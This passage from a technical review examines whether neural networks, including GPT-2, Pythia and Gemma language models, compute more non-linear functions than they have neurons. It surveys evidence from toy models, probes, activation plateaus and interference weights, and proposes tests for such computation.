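The two-neuron network does not compute in superposition, because it computes only one function, whether the names match, and does not record which athlete it has recognised. The number of functions a layer computes should be the number of separate answers the rest of the network can read from it. Counting the eight famous pairs as eight functions would make the network seem to compute many more functions than it has neurons, and with a million athletes the same method would give an absurd count of a million functions.

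### Which tasks and losses led to sharing

The table compares the trained networks whose scoring is clear. It leaves out Adler and colleagues' networks because their channels are evidence of shared neurons but not of a particular ratio of functions to neurons.

| Network and task | What training scored | Solution | More functions than neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues: absolute values | squared error, after a ReLU on each output | shared neurons when inputs are sparse | yes in the hidden layer |
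| Bhagat and colleagues: 100 ReLUs on 50 neurons, clean labels | squared error | no gain over computing half of the functions | no advantage from sharing |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim: the same task | fourth power of the error | codewords of five to seven neurons | yes, at low precision |
| *Compressed Computation*: 4,950 ANDs on 1,000 neurons | squared error, with true ANDs weighted up | every neuron serves every AND | yes, but random neurons do almost as well |
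| *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*: which tokens are active | divergence from equal probabilities | a binary hash for each token | yes, if each token's step counts as a function |
| Eight athletes, six neurons | one verdict, famous or not | a mixture of shared codes and cancelling scores | only in part |

Whether sharing neurons reduces the loss therefore depends on more than the loss's exponent. Squared error gives no reason to share when the outputs are plain weighted sums and every error counts the same. It can give a reason if a ReLU on each output removes negative interference, or if rare cases get extra weight. The extra weight has a large effect in Newgas's experiment. By the rough calculation above, the errors on a single input add up to a total squared error of about 64, because there are almost 5,000 readouts. Returning 0 for every pair would give a total of only 3, one for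 each true AND, so with ordinary squared error the best multiple of that readout would be close to zero. Newgas justified the weighting by the needs of later layers, but whether accuracy on rare true values matters that much to later layers in a real network is an empirical question.

The athlete task differs in that it requires only a single answer, so its loss doesn't reward distinguishing the athletes from each other. If the task also required each athlete's sport, the two cancelling neurons would not be enough, because they give the same output, zero, for every famous pair. The shared code would still work because it identifies the athlete.

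## Observations of language models

The evidence from language models is indirect because nobody has a full list of their features, whereas the researcher chooses the functions in a toy network and can count them. Researchers have argued for computation in superposition from the number of facts a model can recall, found groups of neurons that respond to word pairs, and tested whether models suppress small errors as the theory requires. None of this work establishes that a layer of a language model computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons.

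A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It alternates between attention, which moves information from one token's position to another, and layers of neurons, which process each position separately.

### Memorised facts

Heimersheim has argued that language models probably compute in superposition whenever they recall memorised facts. For example, GPT-2 has memorised facts about Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and many other Michaels. The vector for the token "Michael" can't hold all of these facts, because an activation vector seems to hold only about 30 to 100 active features at a time. The model therefore has to retrieve each fact when the context requires it. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it has to compute something like Michael AND Jordan AND sport, which should lead to "basketball". Researchers generally assume that the layers of neurons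 perform this retrieval. If the model has memorised more facts than it has neurons, it must compute more ANDs than it has neurons.

The last premise is not supported by a count of facts. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total. If it can recall more facts than that and looks up each one in a single layer, at least one layer must look up more facts than it has neurons. That doesn't seem like many facts for a model trained on millions of web pages, but only a test of the model's recall could show whether it can recall that many.

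Each neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. A fact that combines one of a thousand first names, one of a thousand surnames and one of a thousand attributes takes about 30 bits to specify, so at one bit per weight a single neuron's weights could specify about 50 such facts. Giving each fact its own neuron would waste most of this capacity, but that doesn't show that facts share neurons in trained models.

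A model can also recall many facts without computing an AND. Suppose "Michael" adds 1 to the scores of both basketball and swimming, "Jordan" adds 1 to basketball, and "Phelps" adds 1 to swimming. "Michael Jordan" then gives basketball 2 and swimming 1, and "Michael Phelps" gives the reverse. The correct sport scores higher in both cases, although the model has only added scores. A rare surname may also identify the person on its own.

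Adding scores fails when names combine in conflicting ways, as in the task with eight athletes. If Michael Jordan and David Smith played basketball while Michael Smith and David Jordan swam, no set of scores could get all four right. Both pairs contain the same four names, so basketball's total lead over swimming would be the same for each pair. Common first names and surnames probably produce many such conflicts. But attention is also non-linear, so a model could resolve some of them without neurons. The argument's conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how many facts only neurons can resolve, and nobody has estimated that number.

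### Word pairs on shared neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) made the most direct observation of shared neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They studied seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse probes to detect more than 100 features. Sparse probes are linear classifiers that may use only a few neurons. The features included 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two words mean something different together than apart.

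Single neurons seemed to be enough to identify compound words only in a narrow test. For each compound word, the researchers found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished it from other pairs containing one of its words. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and the fragment "International Coven".

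Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security" and were mostly inactive when only one of the two words was present. Each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but these phrases differed from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model.

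Word pairs are well suited to sharing neurons because only one pair can end at any position in a text, so their features are as sparse as possible and never interfere by being active together. The weights also fit the theory. A neuron that should fire only when several inputs coincide needs large input weights and a negative bias. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in early layers and inferred that the first quarter of the layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

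Recognising "social security" means computing an AND of the current token and the previous one, so this result bears more directly on computation in superposition than evidence about storage would. But 21 compound words are far fewer than the roughly 12,000 neurons in even the smallest model. To show that functions outnumber neurons, a study would have to find thousands of word pairs recognised in a single layer.

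The separation also needs a comparison with an untrained layer, because selecting three neurons out of thousands could produce similar results even with random weights. Suppose each token in each of the two positions adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the inputs of 8,000 neurons, and one picks the three neurons that respond most to a chosen pair. By a rough calculation, fewer than one in a billion unrelated pairs would raise the summed input of those three neurons as high, and only about one in 7,000 pairs that share a word with the chosen pair would do so.

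Gurnee and colleagues also note that when a probe needs three neurons to detect a feature, the feature may be a composition of simpler ones rather than an example of superposition. For instance, a model could represent living female soccer players with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. The compound-word neurons respond to many unrelated phrases, which fits superposition better than composition.

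Probes also reveal little about causes. The researchers set some neurons to zero, but only ones that seemed dedicated to a single feature, such as French text. Removing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. For "social security", the corresponding test would remove the three neurons and check whether the model stops treating the phrase as a unit while still handling other phrases mostly as before. The later experiments on error correction and interference weights do not include such a test.

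### Activation plateaus

A model that computes in superposition over many layers has to remove interference, as the error-correction layers do in the theoretical constructions. Small changes to its activations should therefore have little effect. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, July 2024) tested this prediction on the smallest GPT-2 model.

In one experiment, researchers took the activation vector at the last token of short texts, just before the second layer, and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. The model's output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started instead from an artificial vector, drawn from a random distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately. They call the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

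Error correction would explain the plateau. A real activation contains perhaps a hundred active features out of some 20,000. A random perturbation changes many features slightly, and the model would remove these small changes. A perturbation concentrated on a few features should leave the plateau sooner. Heimersheim and Mendel seemed to confirm this prediction too, since moving towards another real activation changed the output earlier than moving in a random direction.

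Lee (2024) found that the comparison behind the second result was flawed because each perturbation direction involved subtracting the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline, and Heimersheim added a note to the original post that the flaw might explain most of the difference.

Sparse autoencoders are small networks that express an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a long learned list. Another prediction is that, if latents are the features that the model protects from noise, artificial activations built from them will have plateaus like those around real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that they do not. Either the latents are not the right features, or a plateau depends on something that a sum of latents does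 not reproduce.

In *Characterizing stable regions*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) compared such flat regions with the regions of activation space in which no neuron switches on or off. The flat regions appear to be much larger, so they are not simply places where the neurons stay in the same state.

Later work traced the plateaus to particular parts of the model. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of texts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They moved an early activation in GPT-2 Large step by step from its value for one text to its value for the other. For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first text and then switched abruptly, while for others it changed steadily.

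The plateaus were flatter when more layers separated the change from the measurement. They disappeared when the researchers held the output of the neurons constant, but holding the output of attention constant had little effect. They also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations.

The neurons were most sensitive to small changes near the boundary between two plateaus, and Shinkle and Heimersheim propose that this pattern compounds from layer to layer. If each of 30 layers reduced a difference by 10%, only about 4% would remain. A plateau therefore doesn't require a layer like Hänni and colleagues' correction layer, which rounds features to clean values.

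### Plateaus without superposition

A model could have plateaus even if it had a neuron for every function. Training rewards similar outputs for inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways, but it does not reward this for vectors unlike any real activation. This would explain why plateaus surround real activations but not random vectors.

High dimensionality also reduces the effect of a random perturbation. In the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model, a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by only 0.036. Rotating a vector 40 degrees toward a random direction therefore adds only about 2% of the vector's length to any given readout, though it also shrinks every existing feature to 77% of its size. If later layers depend on a modest number of readouts and can tolerate this shrinkage, the output will change little.

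These points explain why a model might have plateaus, but not how its layers produce them. Some mechanism must damp the perturbation, and it could count as error correction whether or not the model uses superposition. For example, real activations may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and the layers may push nearby points back onto it. In that case, the features need not be fixed directions.

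Plateau boundaries may also just mark where the model's prediction changes. Shinkle and Heimersheim note that earlier research found a similar rise in sensitivity near the decision boundaries of image classifiers and other classification networks. A plateau alone is therefore weak evidence for computation in superposition.

### Testing two directions together

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) devised a more specific test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. A network that corrects interference while preserving features should be more sensitive to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread over several features.

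They chose two directions, removed any overlap between them, and measured how far they had to perturb an activation along each one before its effect on a late layer passed a threshold. Then they repeated the measurement for mixtures of the two. If each direction alone reaches the threshold at a size of 1, a mixture with components x and y reaches it when

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

The exponent p describes how the model treats mixtures. An even mixture of total size r has a component of r/√2 along each direction, so it reaches the threshold at

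r = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

For p = 2 this is 1, so the mixture is as effective as either direction alone. For very large p it approaches 1.41, because the model then responds only when one component reaches the threshold by itself. An exponent of 2 can't single out more directions than the space has dimensions, so a model with features in superposition needs a higher exponent.

The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. The researchers perturbed the residual stream at layer 2 and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. They tested three kinds of candidate features:

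- Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 directions cover concepts such as gender and wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages.
- Latents come from a sparse autoencoder.
- MELBO directions come from a search for the directions with the largest effect on later layers.

The controls were random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and average differences between unmatched prompts. The last column of the table gives the extra perturbation that an even mixture needs, calculated from each median exponent.

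| Directions | Mean exponent | Median exponent | Extra perturbation for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Unmatched differences | 2.05 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The difference is small but consistent for contrastive directions. Their mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold, the measure of the effect or the source of the texts. It also stayed in this range in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Yi, Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Aya families. Unmatched differences are the most demanding control, because they differ from contrastive directions only in lacking a shared concept. The evidence from MELBO is weaker, because the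 95% confidence interval for its mean exponent (2.01 to 2.42) overlaps the interval for unmatched differences (2.00 to 2.10).

The true exponents may be higher than those measured, because the candidate directions only approximate the model's features. Rotating contrastive directions towards random ones gradually lowered the exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0. The researchers also tested a toy network that uses 1,024 neurons to remove noise from 4,096 to 16,384 features. Its true feature directions had exponents between 3 and 3.4, but directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them had exponents of only 2.3 to 2.6, similar to those in language models. However, the toy network is weak evidence for any particular exponent, because its neurons apply the cube of the hyperbolic tangent, which is nearly flat around zero and therefore suppresses small noise by design.

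The exponent also isn't evidence that functions share neurons. Suppose two features x and y each have their own neuron, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(y − 1). The output stays at zero until one of the features exceeds 1, so an even mixture of the two has to reach a size of 1.41 before the output changes. This is the largest possible effect, even though the network has no superposition of any kind.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider the result consistent with error correction, but they also discuss several other explanations, including the curved surface of real activations. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. An exponent above 2 therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for a feature. The experiments are good evidence that language models respond differently to some meaningful directions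 than to mixtures of them. A model that corrects errors in superposed features should pass this test, but some models without superposition should pass it too.

### Connections that exist only because of overlap

Superposition also affects the weights that connect features. In the example with three features in two dimensions, when one feature is active, its readout is 1 and the other two readouts are −0.5. The negative values come only from the overlap between the features' directions, but someone who read them as a circuit would conclude that each feature inhibits the other two.

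*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections interference weights and considers two main definitions. The first compares the observed weights with the ideal weights the network would have if it did not need to compress its features. The second counts a connection as interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights were unrelated between the copies. Anthropic researchers had seen a similar pattern in a one-layer language model in 2023. In a more complicated toy network, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so a simple cut-off could not separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results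 as very preliminary.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then found specific interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the transformer as direct connections among tokens, positions, features and output scores. To obtain the features, they trained a transcoder, a wider network whose sparsely active units imitate the layer of neurons. The rewritten model had a separate weight for every pair of endpoints, which raised the number of weights to about 331 million.

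One example is the token "IN", which the model has to follow with "E" to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct weight from "IN" instead promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, so its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective connections from "IN". Any effect it does have makes the prediction worse.

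The size of a weight is an unreliable guide to a circuit, because helpful and harmful connections occurred at all sizes. The largest weights were sometimes useful, as in a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights were to pieces of Chinese characters. Ranking connections by their average effect on the output worked better. Removing the lowest-ranked 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of cross-entropy), from a training loss of about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

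Even so, removing interference did not make the model easy to understand. In a random sample, 47.6% of the connections lowered the loss on average, which suggests that tens of millions of useful connections remain. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different choice of features would give a simpler description. Researchers can also trace how a model processes a single input, which leaves out connections between features that are never active together. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for Anthropic's work on such traces. However, each trace explains the model's behaviour on only one input.

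*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* measures how unevenly this overlap affects features in 40 matrices from trained models. Of these, 24 contain the directions of autoencoder latents and 16 contain the output weights of neurons. Their leakage ratios ranged from 1.006 to 1.20, compared with at most 1.0005 for random matrices of the same shapes. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model had ratios below 1.007, so most of the unevenness comes from what the model learned. The ratios are all far below those of the toy networks trained with squared error, which were above 18, but they describe only how evenly the directions are arranged.

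Interference weights are likewise evidence of storage in superposition, not of computation. The connection from "IN" to "utions" runs from the token to the output scores without passing through any neuron. The transcoder describes a layer of 1,024 neurons with 4,096 non-linear features, but this doesn't show how many features the layer computes, because Turner and colleagues chose the number 4,096 before training the transcoder. A wider transcoder would have given a larger number for the same layer.

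## What evidence would show that a real network computes in superposition

Several measurements that seem to reveal computation in superposition, including the transcoder's count of 4,096 features, would give the same result in a network without it.

### Functions that can be read but are not used

A probe can find a function in a layer's activations even if the rest of the network does not use it. Hänni and colleagues conclude this from their theorem that random weights make every pairwise AND readable. They add that even a direction that explains 80% of the variance may be weak evidence that the model uses the concept. Shi and colleagues discuss the problem as the "existence-versus-use gap", which covers both whether training finds the weights that the proofs show to exist and whether later layers use the functions that a layer makes readable.

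Language models may already contain an example. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, reported that linear probes can recover the XOR of seemingly arbitrary pairs of features, even though the XORs tested appeared useless to the model. Hänni and colleagues suggest that these XORs are a by-product, like the ANDs in a random layer. A commenter proposed that they are instead an unused side effect of two features sharing neurons or attention heads. The model would then compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe could detect the difference. Another commenter doubted that all the XORs are useless, since an XOR with "the sentence contains *not*" could help a model handle negation.

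The baseline for a linear XOR probe is 75% accuracy if the four combinations of two features are equally common. The probe can reach this without any non-linear computation by the model, because it can compute OR from the features alone, and OR agrees with XOR on three of the four combinations. One commenter's tentative replication on another model reached at most 75%. Another found that probes on the smallest Pythia model exceeded 75% only in its last layer, at training step 16,000.

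Readable XORs also make it puzzling that probes generalise as often as they do. On texts without feature b, a and a XOR b are identical, so a probe trained to detect a only on those texts can't distinguish them. The two give opposite answers once b is present, yet such probes often still detect a correctly. One possible explanation comes from the dense circuit in *Compressed Computation*, where reading an XOR from its four groups of neurons takes much larger coefficients than reading a single feature, with a sum of squares almost six times as large. Programmers usually penalise large weights when they train a probe, so the probe tends to learn the single feature.

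The same caution applies to probes for grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that a probe can decode a linguistic property that the model doesn't use, and describes work that removes such information from the activations. If the model's predictions then stay the same, the probe has found information that the model doesn't need to make them.

### Counts, losses and geometry

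Finding more features than neurons in a layer doesn't show that the layer computes in superposition either. Li and colleagues point out that several mechanisms are consistent with this finding. The layer may only store features that earlier layers computed, or a later layer may compute each function with its own threshold unit. In principle, a non-linear code could also hold the information for all pairwise ANDs in two numbers per active feature.

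A loss below a baseline is evidence of computation in superposition only if it comes from the intended task. In the compressed-computation model, the lower loss came from the mixing matrix, which added an unintended term to the labels.

The arrangement of feature directions is even weaker evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia et al.) shows that a code can have a leakage ratio of 1, the minimum possible interference, and still be useless. Suppose 100 features share 50 dimensions, with features 1 and 51 both along the first axis, features 2 and 52 along the second, and so on. The leakage is spread evenly, so the ratio is 1, but no readout can tell which of two paired features is active. Random codes are also almost at the minimum.

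All 40 matrices from trained models have higher ratios than random codes of the same shape, and some feature is certain to be unreadable with 4 to 40 fewer active features than in the random codes. The gap between their ratios and those of random codes varies more with the layer than with the number of latents. In the autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, the ratio was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer. In the autoencoders for one layer of a small Pythia model, the ratio stayed near 1.07 while the number of latents grew sixteenfold.

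Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model had lower ratios in all ten layers, which suggests that the excess in that model depends on what it learned. But the ratio can't show whether neurons share functions. Even latents that never become active change it, so two autoencoders that work identically can have different ratios.

### Six levels of claims

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six kinds, according to the evidence each requires. The table illustrates each kind using a function that recognises the phrase "social security".

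| Level | Claim | Evidence for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations contain information about it | Some decoder detects the phrase better than a guess that ignores the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can read it | A weighted sum gives the right value within a stated error |
| 3. Identification | A method recovers its direction | The method finds the direction from the activations alone |
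| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activations | The model behaves the same after the replacement |
| 5. Causal deployment | The network uses it | Changing the feature alters the output through the expected later parts |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation describes the real mechanism | It correctly predicts interventions that played no part in constructing it |

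A result at one level never implies the levels above it, and may not imply those below it. For example, a network's features may be readable even though the activations don't uniquely determine their directions. A replacement may preserve the model's behaviour while working differently.

The XOR probes and the ANDs in a random layer provide evidence only at the first two levels. A claim that a network uses a function is at the fifth level, and a claim about how neurons share that function is at the sixth. Showing computation in superposition also requires such evidence for more functions than the layer has neurons, because even perfect evidence for one phrase doesn't show how many functions the layer computes.

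### Tests for computation in superposition

The failures above suggest what a convincing case would contain.

1. Name the functions and the error criterion before examining the layer. Otherwise a researcher can search through endless combinations of a few neurons until enough functions turn up. The criterion matters because average accuracy is very easy to achieve when almost every AND is false. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, with 1,024 active features among about a trillion, 85% of inputs had at least one wrong output, yet the expected fraction of wrong outputs was below 10⁻²¹. A claim should state whether it covers a typical function, all functions on a typical input, or all functions on every input.

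2. Compare the layer with the best one that doesn't share neurons. This baseline should have the same labels and loss, and should be allowed any cheap improvement, such as a constant output for the functions it ignores. An untrained layer with trained readouts is a separate control. It shares neurons without having learned anything, so it shows how much of the result is due to training.

3. Remove other sources of advantage. Bhagat and colleagues did this when they set the mixing matrix to zero. In a language model, attention, earlier layers and the residual connection could each supply part of a function. The comparison also needs several training runs. Shi and colleagues note that the curves for the mixing matrix come from single runs without error bars, while the evenness of errors under the L4 loss varied little across ten runs.

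4. Find a mechanism that predicts the weights and the errors. The list of codewords with three fitted numbers did this for most of the L4 network's loss. A good mechanism should also predict which inputs fail, as the Bloom filter account did for Gibson's network.

5. Change the shared neurons and compare the effect with a prediction. The swap test in the L4 network is an example. Removing single neurons would provide another, because each neuron there belongs to 10 to 12 codewords of five to seven neurons. Removing one should weaken 10 to 12 functions by roughly a sixth each, whereas in a network with separate neurons it should destroy one function and leave the others intact.

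6. Show that later layers use the results. A researcher can erase one function's value from the layer's output and check whether the model then behaves as if the function were false. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, is weaker evidence. It shows that the model can respond to the direction, but not that it relies on it when processing ordinary text.

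Li and colleagues propose a way to predict errors that also illustrates how easily storage can be mistaken for computation. Suppose the readout for each AND is the sum of its two features' readouts, with a threshold at 1.5. Five feature readouts are then enough to determine whether all the ANDs are correct, without checking every pair. If the two lowest readouts of active features are 0.8 and 0.9, their sum is 1.7, so every true AND is correct. If the highest readout of an active feature is 1.2 and the highest of an inactive one is 0.4, their sum is 1.6, so that pair gives a false positive. For pairs of inactive features, it is enough to check the two with the highest readouts. The distance of these sums from the threshold shows how close the layer came to failing, even when it made no errors.

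If a trained layer's errors matched these predictions, that would explain the errors, but it would not show that the neurons computed the ANDs. Even in a layer that only stores its inputs, adding the readouts of the two inputs and applying a threshold separates true ANDs from false ones. A readout would be evidence of computation if it gave the AND's value without a threshold and no weighted sum of the layer's inputs could match it.

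### Unknown features and an unknown number of functions

These tests are harder to apply to a language model, because nobody knows its true features or how many functions a layer computes. Autoencoders don't settle either question, because the researcher chooses the number of latents and one feature may be split among several of them. Good autoencoder scores are not conclusive either. Shi and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites a comparison in which latents did not consistently outperform simple linear methods at detecting concepts.

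A failed linear probe is also inconclusive, because the probe could miss a feature that the next layer's neurons can read. For example, the code a = f₁ − f₂ stores two sparse features in one dimension. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rarely the features occur, while a readout with a ReLU explains nearly all of it.

A researcher can show that a layer computes in superposition by showing that it computes more functions from some list than it has neurons, without identifying every feature. The researcher can choose functions with a definite meaning outside the model, such as recognising particular word pairs, and test a random sample of them.

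This approach can only give a lower bound, and features outside the list still affect the result. In Li and colleagues' model, independent content in the same vector adds interference even if none of the listed functions uses it. If the listed features make up a quarter of the active directions, the vector has to be four times as wide as it would be if they were the only ones active.

### An experiment on one layer

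The smallest Pythia model would be a practical subject. Each of its layers has 2,048 neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues found signs that early layers use superposition most. A researcher could choose 10,000 two-token phrases made from 1,000 first tokens and 1,000 second tokens. Each phrase should lead to a continuation that neither token suggests on its own. The function for a phrase is 1 at positions where the phrase has just ended and 0 elsewhere.

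Only one phrase can end at a given position, so none of the 10,000 functions is a weighted sum of the others. Scores for single tokens can account for at most 1,999 independent functions, which leaves at least 8,001 that require a combination of tokens. Current methods can handle this step, because researchers can use text statistics to find the phrases before looking at the activations.

The researcher would then draw 500 phrases at random. A phrase might pass if a fixed readout of the layer's output stays within 0.25 of the correct value on 99% of new texts, many of which contain only one of its tokens, and if the model uses the result. The layer writes its output into a residual stream of 512 dimensions, so some interference is unavoidable. For m functions in d dimensions, the inequality in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* gives a minimum root mean square leak of

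√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

This is about 0.04 for 10,000 functions in 512 dimensions, low enough for the criterion to be achievable.

A layer with a separate neuron for each function could pass the test on at most 2,048 phrases from the full list, or about 20% of a random sample. If 60% of the 500 sampled phrases passed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 64%, which implies at least 5,500 functions on the full list. Subtracting the 1,999 that single-token scores could account for would still leave about 3,500, well above the layer's 2,048 neurons.

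The next step is to check that this layer does the combining. Let N(u, v) be the neurons' output when the last two tokens are u and v. For two other tokens p and q, the researcher would calculate

N(social, security) − N(social, q) − N(p, security) + N(p, q)

If the neurons only add a contribution from each token, the terms cancel and the result is zero. A non-zero result could still come from attention or an earlier layer. To exclude this, the researcher could replace the layer's input for "social security" with input(social, q) + input(p, security) − input(p, q). This artificial input contains no signal for the pair of tokens, so any such signal in the output must come from the neurons. The calculation is easy, but a negative result would be hard to interpret if the artificial input is unlike anything the model normally processes.

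Repeating the measurements on an untrained copy of the network, and on a copy with shuffled weights like the one Marks used for the language model LLaMA-2-13B, would show how many phrases a random layer makes readable. A random layer might make most of them readable, in which case the evidence for learned computation would have to come from the interventions.

Researchers can already erase the signal for "social security" from the layer's output and check whether the prediction shifts towards what the model predicts after the two tokens separately. Erasing an equally large random component should have little effect. If the prediction doesn't shift, the model might still use the signal, because the change might be too small to leave the activation plateau or a later layer might detect the phrase again by itself. Researchers can also test whether the set of neurons identifies the phrase by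 transplanting one phrase's neuron activations to another phrase's neurons.

Researchers can only partly trace the connections. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, another Google language model, back through transcoder features. Two first-layer features, each present in about half of the prompts, dominated the signal, and both responded to derogatory language. Such a trace can show which simple cues a probe depends on, but it ends at a probe that the researchers added. To show that the model itself uses the signal, a trace would have to follow it into the model's own later layers.

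Current methods can't predict the weights. No one has published a list of which neurons in a language-model layer serve which functions and then reconstructed the weights from it, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did for 50 neurons. Even for a one-layer model, the description that Turner and colleagues produced contained tens of millions of useful connections. The phrase experiment could therefore show that a layer supplies more functions than it has neurons and that the model uses them, but it wouldn't explain how the neurons jointly produce them. It also wouldn't show whether recognising phrases is the layer's own task or a result of some simpler computation that nobody has yet identified.
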